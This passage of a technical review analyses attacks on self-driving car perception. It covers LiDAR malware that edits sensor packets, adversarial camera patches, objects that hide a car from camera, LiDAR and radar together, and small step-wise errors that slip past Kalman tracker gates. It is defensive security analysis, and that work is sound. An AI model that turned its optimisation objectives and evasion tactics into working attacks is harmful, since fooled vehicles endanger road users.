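*You Can't See Me* found that an unaltered camera image did not reliably make up for missing LiDAR points. In its attack, the sensor records strong false echoes that seem to come from very close by, instead of the real echoes from the object. The sensor or the car's software then discards the false points as too close, which leaves no points in those directions. The researchers tested three fusion models: Frustum ConvNet, AVOD and a late-fusion design from Autoware. The detection rate fell by between 43% and 76%, and the Autoware design failed when the attack removed all of the target's points.

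This can happen because of how a cascaded model is structured. In Frustum ConvNet, the image network can still draw a box around the pedestrian, but the next network cannot place the pedestrian in 3D if the LiDAR points in the corresponding frustum are gone. Autoware Universe's rule for labelling clusters has a similar limitation, because it attaches camera labels to clusters of LiDAR points and a pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR has no cluster.

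To use the camera alone, the software would have to estimate distance from the image. With KITTI's focal length of 721 pixels, a pedestrian who is 60 pixels tall in the image is about 20 m away if they are a 1.7 m adult, but about 14 m away if they are a 1.2 m child. Even such a rough estimate could justify braking, but a model that takes its distances from the LiDAR may never estimate them from the image.

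### How much fused trackers depend on LiDAR

When the sensors disagree, a tracker can do better than a single-frame detector because it already has a position for any object it was following before the attack. Hallyburton and colleagues examined three camera-LiDAR trackers in *What Would Trojans Do?* and concluded that all three depend mainly on LiDAR.

The researchers tested this most directly on EagerMOT, which matches 3D LiDAR detections and 2D camera boxes to existing tracks. Random errors of about 100 pixels in the camera boxes barely changed its performance, but random errors of about half a metre in the LiDAR detections badly degraded it. Removing the camera altogether kept performance within 8.5% of the fused version and slightly improved precision.

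The camera errors were much larger than the LiDAR errors. For a car 25 m away in KITTI, 100 pixels correspond to about 3.5 m sideways, which is twice the car's width and about seven times the half-metre LiDAR error. Camera boxes that far out of place would rarely match the right LiDAR detection, so the noise test probably has nearly the same effect as switching the camera off. If so, it adds little independent evidence to the 8.5% result.

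The study based its conclusions about the other two trackers on their design. DeepFusionMOT uses 3D detections for its first round of matching, so changes to the camera boxes have little effect unless the LiDAR detections change too. JMODT uses camera data to enrich LiDAR features but bases its tracks mainly on the LiDAR's 3D information.

### The trade-off in measured results

The same study measured what happens to a fused tracker when malware in the LiDAR adds or removes objects. It compared LiDAR-only tracking, ordinary fusion with EagerMOT, and two defended versions of fusion that discard objects on which the sensors disagree. These are the results on KITTI.

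| Attack | Effect per frame | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | First defended design | Second defended design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | Extra false tracks | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Object removal | Extra missed tracks | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Ordinary fusion handled removal attacks well because the camera still detected the hidden vehicles, and EagerMOT can continue a track using camera boxes alone. It was much weaker against false objects, where the camera only halved the number of extra false tracks. The defended designs stopped nearly all the false tracks but lost most of the protection against removal, because neither can distinguish an object added to one sensor's data from an object erased from it.

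The malware study and *You Can't See Me* tested different things, which may explain why the good removal result for ordinary fusion in the former seems to conflict with the latter. The malware targeted only vehicles that it had detected for at least four frames, so the tracker probably already had a 3D position to carry forward. The tracker would have no such position for a pedestrian whom the LiDAR never detected. The low number of missed tracks also does not prove that the car was safe, because the study's safety measure counted only cases in which the car perceived a danger that did not exist, whereas removal hides real dangers.

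Camera-LiDAR fusion sometimes performed worse than LiDAR alone. In one attack, malware replayed recent LiDAR data in reverse order, so vehicles appeared to retrace their paths. On the KITTI dataset, this added 2.22 false tracks per frame with ordinary fusion and 1.36 with LiDAR alone. This may be because the camera and LiDAR can then detect the same car in different places, and software that accepts a detection from either sensor may keep both. However, fusion did slightly better than LiDAR alone under the same attack on the nuScenes dataset, and the researchers had not tuned the fusion design to limit false tracks.

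### An attacker inside the sensor

All of these tracking results assume an attacker who has altered the LiDAR's software or hardware. The attacker could do this through a tampered component, a malicious software update or remote access to the car. A LiDAR sends its measurements to the car's computer in packets, and the attacker's malware edits these packets before they arrive. To hide a vehicle, the malware replaces the measured distances to that vehicle with values estimated from the background around it.

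The malware can change distances but not directions because the packets have a fixed layout. The receiving computer can also check that packets arrive on time and contain a plausible number of points. Still, the malware has a large advantage over a laser because it could run in many cars at once. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting offer no protection because the malware changes the data after the sensor has measured correctly. Encrypting the link to the car's computer would not help either, since the false data would be encrypted along with the rest.

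The researchers tested the malware on recorded data and in simulated runs of Apollo, where a false object caused an emergency stop and a reverse replay caused a crash. They did not install it in a real LiDAR. They note that a sensor may lack the computing power to run the detector the malware uses to choose targets, though the attacks in the Apollo runs did not need it.

This kind of attack became a political issue in the United States in 2026 because of the growing use of Chinese-made sensors. The Shanghai company Hesai sells about a third of the world's automotive LiDARs by its own count, and its customers include Zoox, according to Quartz (2026). The Pentagon lists Hesai as a Chinese military company, but American firms may still buy its sensors for civilian use. In August, TechCrunch reported that the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory was examining Chinese-made LiDARs for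 security weaknesses. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* says the report relied on two unnamed sources, who said one or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry were paying for the work. The laboratory declined to discuss it. A bill in Congress, the SAFE LiDAR Act, would ban LiDARs from firms based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act*.

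None of these reports describes anyone using a LiDAR to attack a car, but an accident has shown how widely one software fault can spread. In 2024, a faulty Hesai update ran into a leap-year bug and froze all of the company's sensors on the same day, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company*.

Miroslav Pajic, who co-wrote *What Would Trojans Do?*, demonstrated to CNBC that compromised LiDARs could report objects that did not exist and miss real ones. According to Quartz, Hesai's chief executive, David Li, replied that self-driving cars also use cameras and radar, so the failure of one sensor would not leave them blind. That is a reasonable answer for a LiDAR that stops working, since software can notice missing data and slow the car down, but it is less convincing for one that keeps sending plausible false data. In the KITTI tests, ordinary fusion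 coped with most attacks in which the malware removed an object, but attacks that inserted one still added 0.44 false tracks per frame.

### Attacks through the camera alone

*Fusion is Not Enough* found that attacks on the camera alone do more harm than they would if fusion depended mainly on LiDAR. It attacked six fusion models with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns visible to the camera, and left the LiDAR data unchanged.

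They first worked out which parts of the image each model was most sensitive to. They altered the image x using a pattern p and a mask M, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each part of the picture:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. An optimiser then adjusted p and M to minimise

L(adv) + λ L(mask)

The first term is small when the model gives every object a low confidence score, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. λ sets the balance between the two. The mask therefore stays strong only where changing the image lowers those scores the most.

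Four of the models were sensitive mainly where there were objects, but the two versions of BEVFusion were sensitive across the whole scene, including the road. The researchers therefore tried two kinds of patch on nuScenes data, one attached to the target and one lying on the road. The table shows the target's average confidence score for the attached patch and mean average precision for the road patch. Mean average precision is the detection score averaged over all types of object, on a scale from 0 to 1.

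| Model | Target's confidence, without and with a patch on it | Overall precision, without and with a patch on the road |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |
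| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 → 0.095 | 0.519 → 0.514 |

The patch on the target worked against every model. On average, it cut the fusion models' confidence from 0.728 to 0.156, even though the LiDAR still returned all the target's points. LiDAR gave only modest protection. The fusion models lost 69% to 89% of their confidence, compared with 90% for the camera-only model.

The road patch affected only the two versions of BEVFusion, but it hid objects that the patch did not touch. In the PKU version, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. The researchers designed the patch for a specific spot where the victim vehicle is stationary, such as a junction, so the result does not show that it would work on a passing car.

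The physical evidence is limited. The researchers photographed pedestrians with a printed patch on a closed road, then replaced the front camera images in 30 nuScenes frames of similar layout with these photographs. The average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, in which different people stood in similar positions.

### How both findings can be true

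The two studies tested different kinds of fusion. EagerMOT receives detections from a LiDAR detector that does not use the camera image. A patch can make the camera software miss a car, but it cannot change the LiDAR detection, so EagerMOT can keep tracking the car. The six models in *Fusion is Not Enough* combine camera and LiDAR data before they detect objects. In these models, corrupted camera features can lower the score of an object that the LiDAR measured correctly.

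They also changed the camera data in different ways. Hallyburton and colleagues added random errors to the camera boxes, whereas the patches came from an optimiser that used the model's internal weights to find the most damaging pattern. An input can contribute little under normal conditions and still do great harm when someone chooses its values deliberately. As a simplified example, suppose a model calculates an object's score as

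s = 0.9 l + 0.1 c

where *l* and *c* are the LiDAR and camera features, both normally equal to 1. Without the camera, *c* is 0 and the score falls only from 1.0 to 0.9, so the camera seems almost irrelevant. But a network's internal features need not stay between 0 and 1. If a patch pushes *c* to −6, the score falls to 0.3, and the software may discard the object.

The claim in *What Would Trojans Do?* that camera-only attacks have minimal effect on safety is therefore too broad if it covers every kind of fusion. It rests on noise tests and the design of three trackers, and all five attacks the study measured were on the LiDAR. However, the patches require access to the model's weights, which robotaxi companies keep secret, while the malware needs no knowledge of the driving software. Neither study tried an optimised patch against a tracker such as EagerMOT. Such a tracker would probably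 keep tracking the object using LiDAR data, unless the software also required the camera to confirm it.

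## Can an attacker deceive the camera and the LiDAR together?

In nearly all the attacks described so far, at least one sensor still had correct data. Even in the frustum attack, where false LiDAR points agree with the camera, the image is genuine. If an attacker deceives both sensors in the same way, the software has no correct data to compare against. No fusion rule can recover a pedestrian that neither sensor detects, and even software that requires the sensors to agree will accept a false car that both report.

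Suppose each sensor normally detects a car ahead 99% of the time, and the software accepts a detection from either. If an attacker cuts the LiDAR's rate to 5%, the camera keeps the combined rate at about 99%. If the attacker cuts both rates to 5%, the combined rate falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

### What a joint attack has to achieve

The two sensors measure different things, so a method that works on one may not affect the other. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects a LiDAR. They also noted that nobody had studied whether the lasers used against LiDARs could fool a car's camera software.

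An attacker could use a separate method for each sensor, but then the two effects have to match in space and time. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 30 m away spans only 14 pixels in KITTI's camera images. If the false image is half a degree out of place, it is 6 pixels away from the false LiDAR points, nearly half the pedestrian's width. KITTI's LiDAR also takes a tenth of a second per sweep, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m, so the attacker has to keep adjusting both effects as the car approaches.

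A physical object avoids the alignment problem because both sensors detect it in the same place at the same time. The mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used against LiDAR may also avoid it, since a camera would see the reflection in the same direction as the LiDAR does.

### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

Cao and colleagues looked for a shape that both sensors' software would miss. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and altered its surface slightly. In outline, they solved

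minimise E[L(S′) + λR(S′)], with Δ(S′, S) ≤ ε

Here S is the original shape and S′ is the altered one. L adds up the confidence scores that the camera and LiDAR networks give the object. R penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look suspicious, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. ε limits how far S′ can differ from S. E is an average over many positions and angles, so that the object stays hidden as the car approaches.

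The LiDAR part of the attack was difficult because detectors such as Apollo's summarise the points in each grid cell. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny change in the object's shape usually leaves the count unchanged but occasionally changes it by one. A gradient-based optimiser can't use a count that changes this way, so the researchers replaced the sharp cell boundary with a steep but smooth one.

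The researchers tested four combinations of detectors from Apollo and Autoware, digitally inserting the altered objects into 100 KITTI scenes where the software had detected the unaltered versions. Neither sensor's detector found the altered cone or an altered bench in any scene. Both detectors missed an altered toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. When both detectors missed an object, the rule for combining their results made no difference. They did not test feature-level fusion.

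The attack depends heavily on knowledge of the victim's software. Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, and a search that used the networks' scores but not their internal workings succeeded in 9%. Toy cars designed for one combination of detectors worked on the others about 75% of the time. However, the four combinations were built from just two LiDAR networks, both from Apollo, and two camera networks, so this is weak evidence that the attack would work on a robotaxi with unfamiliar software.

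In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs that used it and stopped in all 100 runs that used a normal cone. All the runs used the same single-lane road and differed only slightly, so they are closer to one repeated scenario than to 100 separate tests.

The physical evidence is less complete. The researchers printed a full-size altered cube, 75 cm wide, and drove a LiDAR-equipped car around it. Apollo's LiDAR detector found an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in 1 of 108. The researchers lost access to the car before they could run the full-size camera test, so they tested both sensors on a model road with a cone at less than one-sixth scale. The software detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both detectors missed the altered one at 18.

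### Hiding a car from radar as well

Many self-driving cars also have radar, which lasers and printed patterns don't affect. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) presents an object that deceives all three sensors. It is a flat board with a metal surface and a coloured pattern. An attacker places the board near the car they want to hide.

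The pattern misleads the camera software, and the board's position changes the LiDAR points so that they mislead the LiDAR detector. At the right angle, the metal surface reflects radar waves away from the victim vehicle. It doesn't have to cover the whole target, because radar software ignores echoes below a threshold to avoid constant false alarms from trees, buildings and lamp posts. The attacker only has to weaken the target's echo enough to fall below that threshold.

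The researchers drove a test car with all three sensors towards a stationary car, from 30 m away to 5 m. Drones held two small boards near the target. In a second experiment, they disguised the boards as advertising and fixed them to the target. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the target.

| Test | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drone attack | 97% | 99% | 100% |
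| Boards held by drones | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| Before the advertising attack | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards disguised as advertising | 6% | 1% | 0% |

With the drones, the attack hid the target from all three sensors in 90% of frames. Most of the detections in the other frames came in the last 10 m. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated car hit the target in both scenes they had tested. Without the attack, it stopped 8 m short.

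This is much better physical evidence than the model road, but it still assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the victim's software and can choose the location and prepare the boards for it. In the reported tests, the car never went faster than 20 mph, and its detectors, YOLOv3 and PointPillars, date from 2018 and 2019. In simulations on KITTI, the attack also worked on newer designs, including BEVFusion, whose detection rate fell from 100% to 8%.

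Retraining made both kinds of object less effective but did not stop either. The success rate fell to 69% for Cao and colleagues' bench against one combination of detectors, and to 50% for the boards.

### False evidence in both sensors

Both of those attacks hide something real without sending light into the LiDAR. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) instead proposes injecting a fake pedestrian or car into the data from both sensors. An infrared projector would make the camera detect the fake object, while a laser or radio interference would add matching points to the LiDAR data.

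The attack targets feature-level fusion, such as MVX-Net's. When false LiDAR points line up with the false camera image of a pedestrian, the network combines them with the pedestrian's image features, so the data from the two sensors don't conflict. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's weights, but does need a good estimate of how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other.

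Khan and Hasan altered 400 KITTI scenes on a computer, without building any of this equipment. They pasted a picture of a false car into half of the images and a false pedestrian into the other half, and added matching points to the point clouds. The software reported the false object in 85.5% of the scenes (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians). An attack counted as a success if it scored above 0.5, and the average confidence was 0.75 for cars but only 0.56 for pedestrians.

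The 85.5% success rate probably does not measure the benefit of deceiving both sensors. The detector was based on PointPillars, which Sun and colleagues had already fooled more than 80% of the time with LiDAR points alone. Khan and Hasan do not report testing the false points with an unaltered image, or with a false image in the wrong place. If the success rate stayed near 85% in those tests, deceiving the camera would add little.

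The physical version also has problems that the simulation leaves out. Khan and Hasan mention strong sunlight, sensor noise and the need for precise timing. Projecting onto the road, as in their main example, also creates a geometric problem. From a camera 1.65 m above a flat road, the top of a 1.5 m high car at 30 m lines up with a point on the road 330 m away. A pattern on the road would therefore have to stretch for 300 m to fill the same part of the image as the car. A pedestrian taller than 1.65 m would extend above the horizon, where there is no road to project onto. On the LiDAR side, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* reports using a laser to inject chosen shapes into only one sensor, the old VLP-16.

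### Tape over the sensors

An attacker can also tamper with the victim vehicle itself. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, USENIX's vehicle security conference. The attacker puts a particular kind of tape over the LiDAR or the camera, according to Laskov (2026) in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*.

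Laskov gives no success rates and does not say whether the attack works on both sensors at once. If the tape shifts the apparent direction of objects, as the title suggests, it could produce an error that a spoofing laser cannot. The tape also stays in place while the car moves, so the attacker does not have to keep anything in sync. But the attacker must touch the car beforehand, and anyone who inspects or cleans the sensors could find the tape.

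### How realistic are the three main attacks?

| | Cao and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Khan and Hasan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Hide an object on the road | Hide a car | Create a false car or pedestrian |
| Knowledge needed | The victim's detectors | The victim's detectors and fusion | The relative position of the sensors |
| Physical test | LiDAR at full size, both sensors on a model road | All three sensors at full size, up to 20 mph | None |
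| Effect on driving | Collision in 100 of 100 simulated runs | Simulated collision in both scenes | Not tested |

Zhu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they deceived real sensors on a moving car. The evidence is weakest for Khan and Hasan's attack, which requires the least knowledge of the software. So there is good evidence that an attacker can hide a real object from both sensors, at least with full knowledge of the software. There is very little evidence that an attacker can make both sensors report the same false object on a real road.

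### Does radar make a joint attack harder?

Radar can make a joint attack harder, but the benefit depends on how the software uses the radar data. Zhu and colleagues compared their boards with an earlier attack, which used a printed object on the target car's roof to fool cameras and LiDAR. In the KITTI simulations, the roof object cut the camera's detection rate to 1% and the LiDAR's to 51%, but the radar still detected the car every time. They counted the car as detected if any sensor detected it, so the roof object never hid it. Without radar, the object would have hidden the car in about half of the scenes.

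A majority vote would have removed most of that protection. The radar's detection would have counted only if the camera or the LiDAR also detected the car, so the car would again have gone undetected about half of the time. More generally, an attacker who controls two sensors can decide any majority vote among three. Letting radar overrule the others would prevent this, but then any stray radar echo could make the self-driving car brake.

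In many fusion models, radar has less influence on the result than the other sensors. Zhu and colleagues attacked one sensor at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence to estimate how much each sensor influences the result.

| Model | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| HD-FPNet | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| RadarNet | 90% | not used | 10% |
| CRFNet | not used | 77% | 23% |
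| LFusion | not used | 31% | 69% |
| RRPN | not used | 1% | 99% |

WBFusion, which combines finished detections, is the only one that relies on its sensors about equally. In HD-FPNet, radar has so little influence that it could hardly correct the camera's errors. RRPN relies too much on radar. It uses radar to decide where to look for objects, so hiding a car from the radar alone may be enough to make RRPN miss it. *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, a USENIX poster, tested five camera-radar designs and also found that radar did not fully compensate for a blurred camera image. All five got steadily worse as the blur increased.

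Radar may be more useful against false objects than against hidden ones. An attacker can hide a car from radar with only a metal surface at the right angle, but a false car created with light returns no radar echo, so the attacker would also have to transmit a false one. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier attacks that transmitted false echoes needed timing accurate to less than a nanosecond or a transmitter at a fixed angle and distance. In those experiments, the researchers either connected the transmitter to the victim's radar by cable or kept both still.

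## Does tracking over many frames filter out false detections?

Most of the success rates so far are measured on single frames, but a self-driving car rarely acts on one frame. Its tracker links detections over time and drops those that don't fit, which removes many brief errors. Tracking gives much less protection against a false object that appears in most frames and moves like a real vehicle. The tracker can even keep tracking such an object through frames in which the attack fails.

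### Predict, compare and update

Most trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, a method for estimating position and motion from noisy measurements. Apollo, Autoware and the driver-assistance software openpilot all use one, according to Hallyburton and colleagues. For each track, the filter stores an estimate of the object's position and velocity, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

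When a new frame arrives, the filter first predicts where the object should be by now. It then compares the prediction with the new detection and calculates the difference *z*. Finally, it updates its estimate by moving part of the way towards the detection:

new estimate = prediction + K × z

The gain K depends on which of the two is more reliable. Suppose the filter predicts that the car ahead is 25 m away, with a typical error of 0.4 m, and the detector has a typical error of 0.3 m. Then

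K = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.64

If the detector reports 26 m, the new estimate is 25.64 m. The filter also raises its estimate of the car's speed, because the car is farther away than predicted.

### The gate

Before it updates a track, the tracker tests whether the detection is close enough to the prediction to belong to the same object. This test is the gate. The usual version calculates

g = zᵀQ⁻¹z

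Here *z* is the difference as a vector and Q is its covariance matrix, which describes how large the difference normally is in each direction. If the filter's error estimates are right, g follows a chi-squared distribution. The tracker accepts the detection if g is below a threshold set so that 99% of genuine detections pass.

In one dimension, g is the squared difference divided by the squared uncertainty, and the 99% threshold is 6.63. The errors of 0.4 m and 0.3 m in the example combine to an uncertainty of 0.5 m. If a frustum attack suddenly moves the detected car by 7 m, g is 49 / 0.25 = 196, and the gate rejects the detection. A 1 m step gives g = 4, so the detection passes.

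However, the prediction depends on detections that the tracker has already accepted, so a series of small errors can move the gate. Suppose the tracker runs at five frames per second and five detections in a row each land 1 m beyond the prediction. With a matching gain for speed, each one also raises the estimated speed by 1.6 m/s. After one second, the track is 6.4 m too far away and receding at 8 m/s, although the real car has kept its distance. The last detection is 6.8 m from the real car, nearly as far as the jump that the gate rejected, but each of the five detections scored only 4.

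A detection that fails the gate isn't necessarily discarded, because the tracker may use it to start a new track. For a false car in an empty lane, there is no earlier track to compare it with. Trackers therefore also need a way to determine whether an object exists.

### How a track gains confidence

The classical method is the track score, which Hallyburton and colleagues describe in their study of malware in the LiDAR. It is the logarithm of the odds that the track is real:

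L = ln(P(real) / P(false))

A score of 0 means even odds. The probability that the object is real follows from the score as

P(real) = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ)

In each frame, a sensor that detects the object adds to the score, and it adds more if the detection is close to the tracker's prediction. A sensor that misses the object adds ln(1 − P(D)), a negative number, where P(D) is the probability that the sensor should have detected it. The tracker passes the track to prediction and planning only once the score exceeds a threshold.

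The malware study points out that one sensor can outweigh another under this rule. Suppose the camera should detect a car 90% of the time, so each miss lowers the score by about 2.3 (ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3). If each LiDAR update raises the score by 3, a false car that only the LiDAR detects still gains 0.7 per frame. Starting from even odds, its score reaches about 7 after ten frames, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99.9% that the car is real.

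This result depends heavily on the assumed values. If the LiDAR adds 3 to the track's score in each frame and the camera should detect the car 99% of the time, each camera miss subtracts 4.6, so the score falls by 1.6 per frame. With the same LiDAR gain, the score breaks even at a camera detection rate of 95%. Software could reasonably assume a higher rate for a nearby car in daylight, but the same assumption would make it drop real objects at night or behind a lorry.

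Smooth motion also matters for detections that pass the gate, because the standard formula subtracts g / 2 from what each detection adds to the track's score. The 1 m step passes with g = 4, so it adds 2 less than a perfect match would. If a perfect match adds 3, the step adds only 1, which is too little to make up for the camera's misses. The frustum attack can build up a score more easily because the camera still detects the real car in the same direction, so both sensors may add to the false track's score. One of the study's defences is based on keeping a separate score for each sensor, which would expose a track supported only by LiDAR.

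### What tracking removes and what it preserves

Simpler trackers count frames instead of adding up scores. Suppose a tracker confirms an object only after detecting it in three consecutive frames, and an attacker has 2 seconds, or 20 frames at 10 frames per second. If the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, the chance of getting at least three successes in a row is as follows.

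| Success rate per frame | Chance of a confirmed false track within 2 s |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 99.9% |

Tracking therefore widens the gap between weak and strong attacks. Naive spoofing succeeded less than 5% of the time against most of the fusion models in the 2022 study, so it would hardly ever produce a track. An attack with the 80% success rate that Sun and colleagues measured against LiDAR-only detectors would almost always produce one. However, real frames are not independent, because a pattern that works in one frame often works in the next, so even a weak attack could occasionally succeed in many consecutive frames.

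Tracking also protects real objects from brief removal attacks. When a detection is missing, the tracker "coasts", continuing the track for a while from its prediction alone. To hide an object from a LiDAR-only tracker, an attacker has to keep it hidden for longer than the coasting time. With the numbers above, a track with a score of 7 falls back to even odds after about three missed frames. If the camera still detects the object, and each camera detection also adds 3 to the score, the score keeps rising even while the LiDAR misses the object.

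The same mechanism prolongs false tracks. Once the tracker has confirmed a false car, it coasts through frames in which the attack fails and for a short time after the attack stops. The gate widens during coasting because uncertainty grows. If the prediction error in the example grows from 0.4 m to 1.2 m, a detection 3 m from the prediction scores 5.9 and passes. With the original error, it would have scored 36 and been rejected.

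### Two frustum attacks on a tracker

Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that isolated false detections would not survive in a real car, partly because the software can also check them against a map. They tested whether a sustained frustum attack could get through. Frustum PointNet supplied five detections per second to a Kalman filter with a 99% gate, which tracked position, velocity and acceleration. They added the false points but did not force the detector to report them or the gate to accept them.

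The first case was a large intersection where the real cars were initially stationary and the target vehicle was 35 m away. Over 2 seconds, the researchers injected ten clusters of points that made a car behind the target seem to accelerate towards the victim vehicle. Eight of the ten produced detections that the tracker accepted. The software extrapolated the resulting track and predicted a collision in just over 1 second.

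This false car's motion was not very realistic. If the car started from rest, it must have reached at least 6 m/s² to cover the distance in time, an acceleration typical of a sports car at full throttle. The filter's gate did not reject such an acceleration, but a stricter check on plausible motion might have.

In the second case, the victim vehicle was following another car on a motorway at 25 m/s. The tracker already had a precise track of that car, so the gate was narrow and the attack was harder. Over five frames, or 1 second, the researchers placed false points gradually farther beyond the car. It seemed to pull away at an increasing rate, although the real gap had not changed, and adaptive cruise control could respond by speeding up. The track also became less certain, which would give some warning to software that takes uncertainty into account.

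These are single examples rather than success rates, and the choice of detector made the attacks easier. Frustum PointNet reports only one object per frustum, and the researchers ran a separate tracker for each frustum, so a tracker that received the false car did not receive the real one. If it had received both, it would probably have matched the real car to the existing track, because the real car would have been closer to the track's predicted position.

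### How much did tracking filter in longer tests?

The malware study provides better evidence because it measured errors before and after tracking in 171 recorded driving sequences. The table shows the average increase in errors per frame when malware inserted a false object or moved a real one within its frustum.

| Attack and dataset | Extra false detections | Extra false tracks, LiDAR only | Extra false tracks, ordinary fusion |
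|---|---|---|---|
| False object, KITTI | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| False object, nuScenes | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Frustum attack, KITTI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Frustum attack, nuScenes | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

On KITTI, LiDAR-only tracking removed almost none of the false objects, probably because the malware kept each one in view for several seconds and moved it smoothly. Tracking removed more on nuScenes, especially under the frustum attack. Its frames are farther apart in time, so a moving object shifts more between them and may be harder to match to its track.

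Adding the camera reduced false tracks from objects placed without regard to the scene, but increased them under the frustum attack. On KITTI, fusion produced more false tracks than false detections. One possible reason is that EagerMOT used the real car's camera bounding box to continue a false track when the LiDAR detection was missing. The untuned fusion design in the malware study also produced many false tracks without any attack.

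Coasting did little against sustained removal. On KITTI, the attack caused 0.54 extra missed detections per frame, and still caused 0.49 extra missed tracks per frame with LiDAR-only tracking. On nuScenes, both figures were 0.39.

### Prediction can enlarge an error or discard it

A tracking error grows when the software predicts where the object will be. In the earlier example of five small steps, the track was 6.4 m too far away and its speed was wrong by 8 m/s. The position predicted for 3 seconds later would be wrong by about 30 m.

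The 2025 survey of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues turns these effects into rules. It grades the "continuity" of an error as low if it affects one frame, medium if it affects several frames unreliably, and high if it affects every frame. An attack that works in less than 90% of frames can reach medium at most. Under the survey's rules, medium continuity is enough to cause a tracking error, but a prediction error requires high continuity. However, tracking can raise an error from medium to high by filling the gaps, so an attack that fails in some frames could still mislead the prediction module. For both tracking and prediction errors, the false detection also has to change over time, for instance by moving.

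The survey considers it more feasible for a LiDAR spoofing attack to create a moving false car at medium distance, so that the victim vehicle predicts a collision, than to place one directly in front of the vehicle.

The rules are expert judgements rather than measurements. Two experts applied them to each attack and settled disagreements by discussion. Fifteen other specialists later reviewed examples and mostly found them accurate, but only 53% approved of how the method represents uncertainty.

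Complete driving stacks also contain filters that simplified tests leave out. Apollo smooths an object's path before prediction and may not predict its motion if it is moving too slowly. Only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings does Apollo use the neural predictor that earlier attacks exploited. Otherwise, the lanes largely determine the prediction. According to the survey, it is therefore doubtful that one published attack, in which objects placed around a parked car make the car seem about to move, would work on Apollo. The survey also cites an experiment in which misleading the predictor for six frames was much harder than misleading it for one.

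### Newer attacks on tracking

No published study appears to have tested a laser attack on a camera-LiDAR tracker in a moving car. Zhang and colleagues found that most tracking attacks assume a camera-only system, and that only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested with sensor fusion. More recently, Khan and Hasan tested their false objects on separate KITTI scenes, without a tracker. The ATLAS benchmark, also more recent, keeps each false car in the data for 32 frames, the upper end of the range that modern multi-frame detectors use, but it scores detections rather than tracks.

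The clearest recent example of an attack designed to survive tracking uses only a camera. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a pattern for the side of a vehicle that shifts its detected position a little more in each frame, as the victim's viewing angle changes. They optimised the pattern to maximise

Σ dₖ − λ Σ (dₖ₊₁ − dₖ − s)²

where dₖ is the shift in frame *k* and *s* is the desired increase per frame. The first sum rewards a large total shift, and the second penalises uneven steps, which a tracker would be more likely to reject. λ sets the balance between them. The result resembles a vehicle cutting into the victim's lane.

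Three frames were enough to get this error through two different combinations of tracker, predictor and planner. Up to 87.5% of simulated attacks on nuScenes images led to hard braking. Ju and colleagues optimised the attack with full access to a detector and used a planning pipeline to choose the direction and size of the shift. They did not test it on a car with LiDAR, where a correct distance measurement might counteract the shift.

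An attacker may also be able to disrupt a track by changing an object's detected class, without moving the object. Apollo and Autoware are less likely to match a detection to a track if the two have different classes. For a demonstration in the 2025 survey, researchers changed the label of a car in the nuScenes dataset to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker AB3DMOT dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the software to predict the car's motion. The researchers changed the label directly, so the demonstration does not show how easily LiDAR spoofing could cause the same error.

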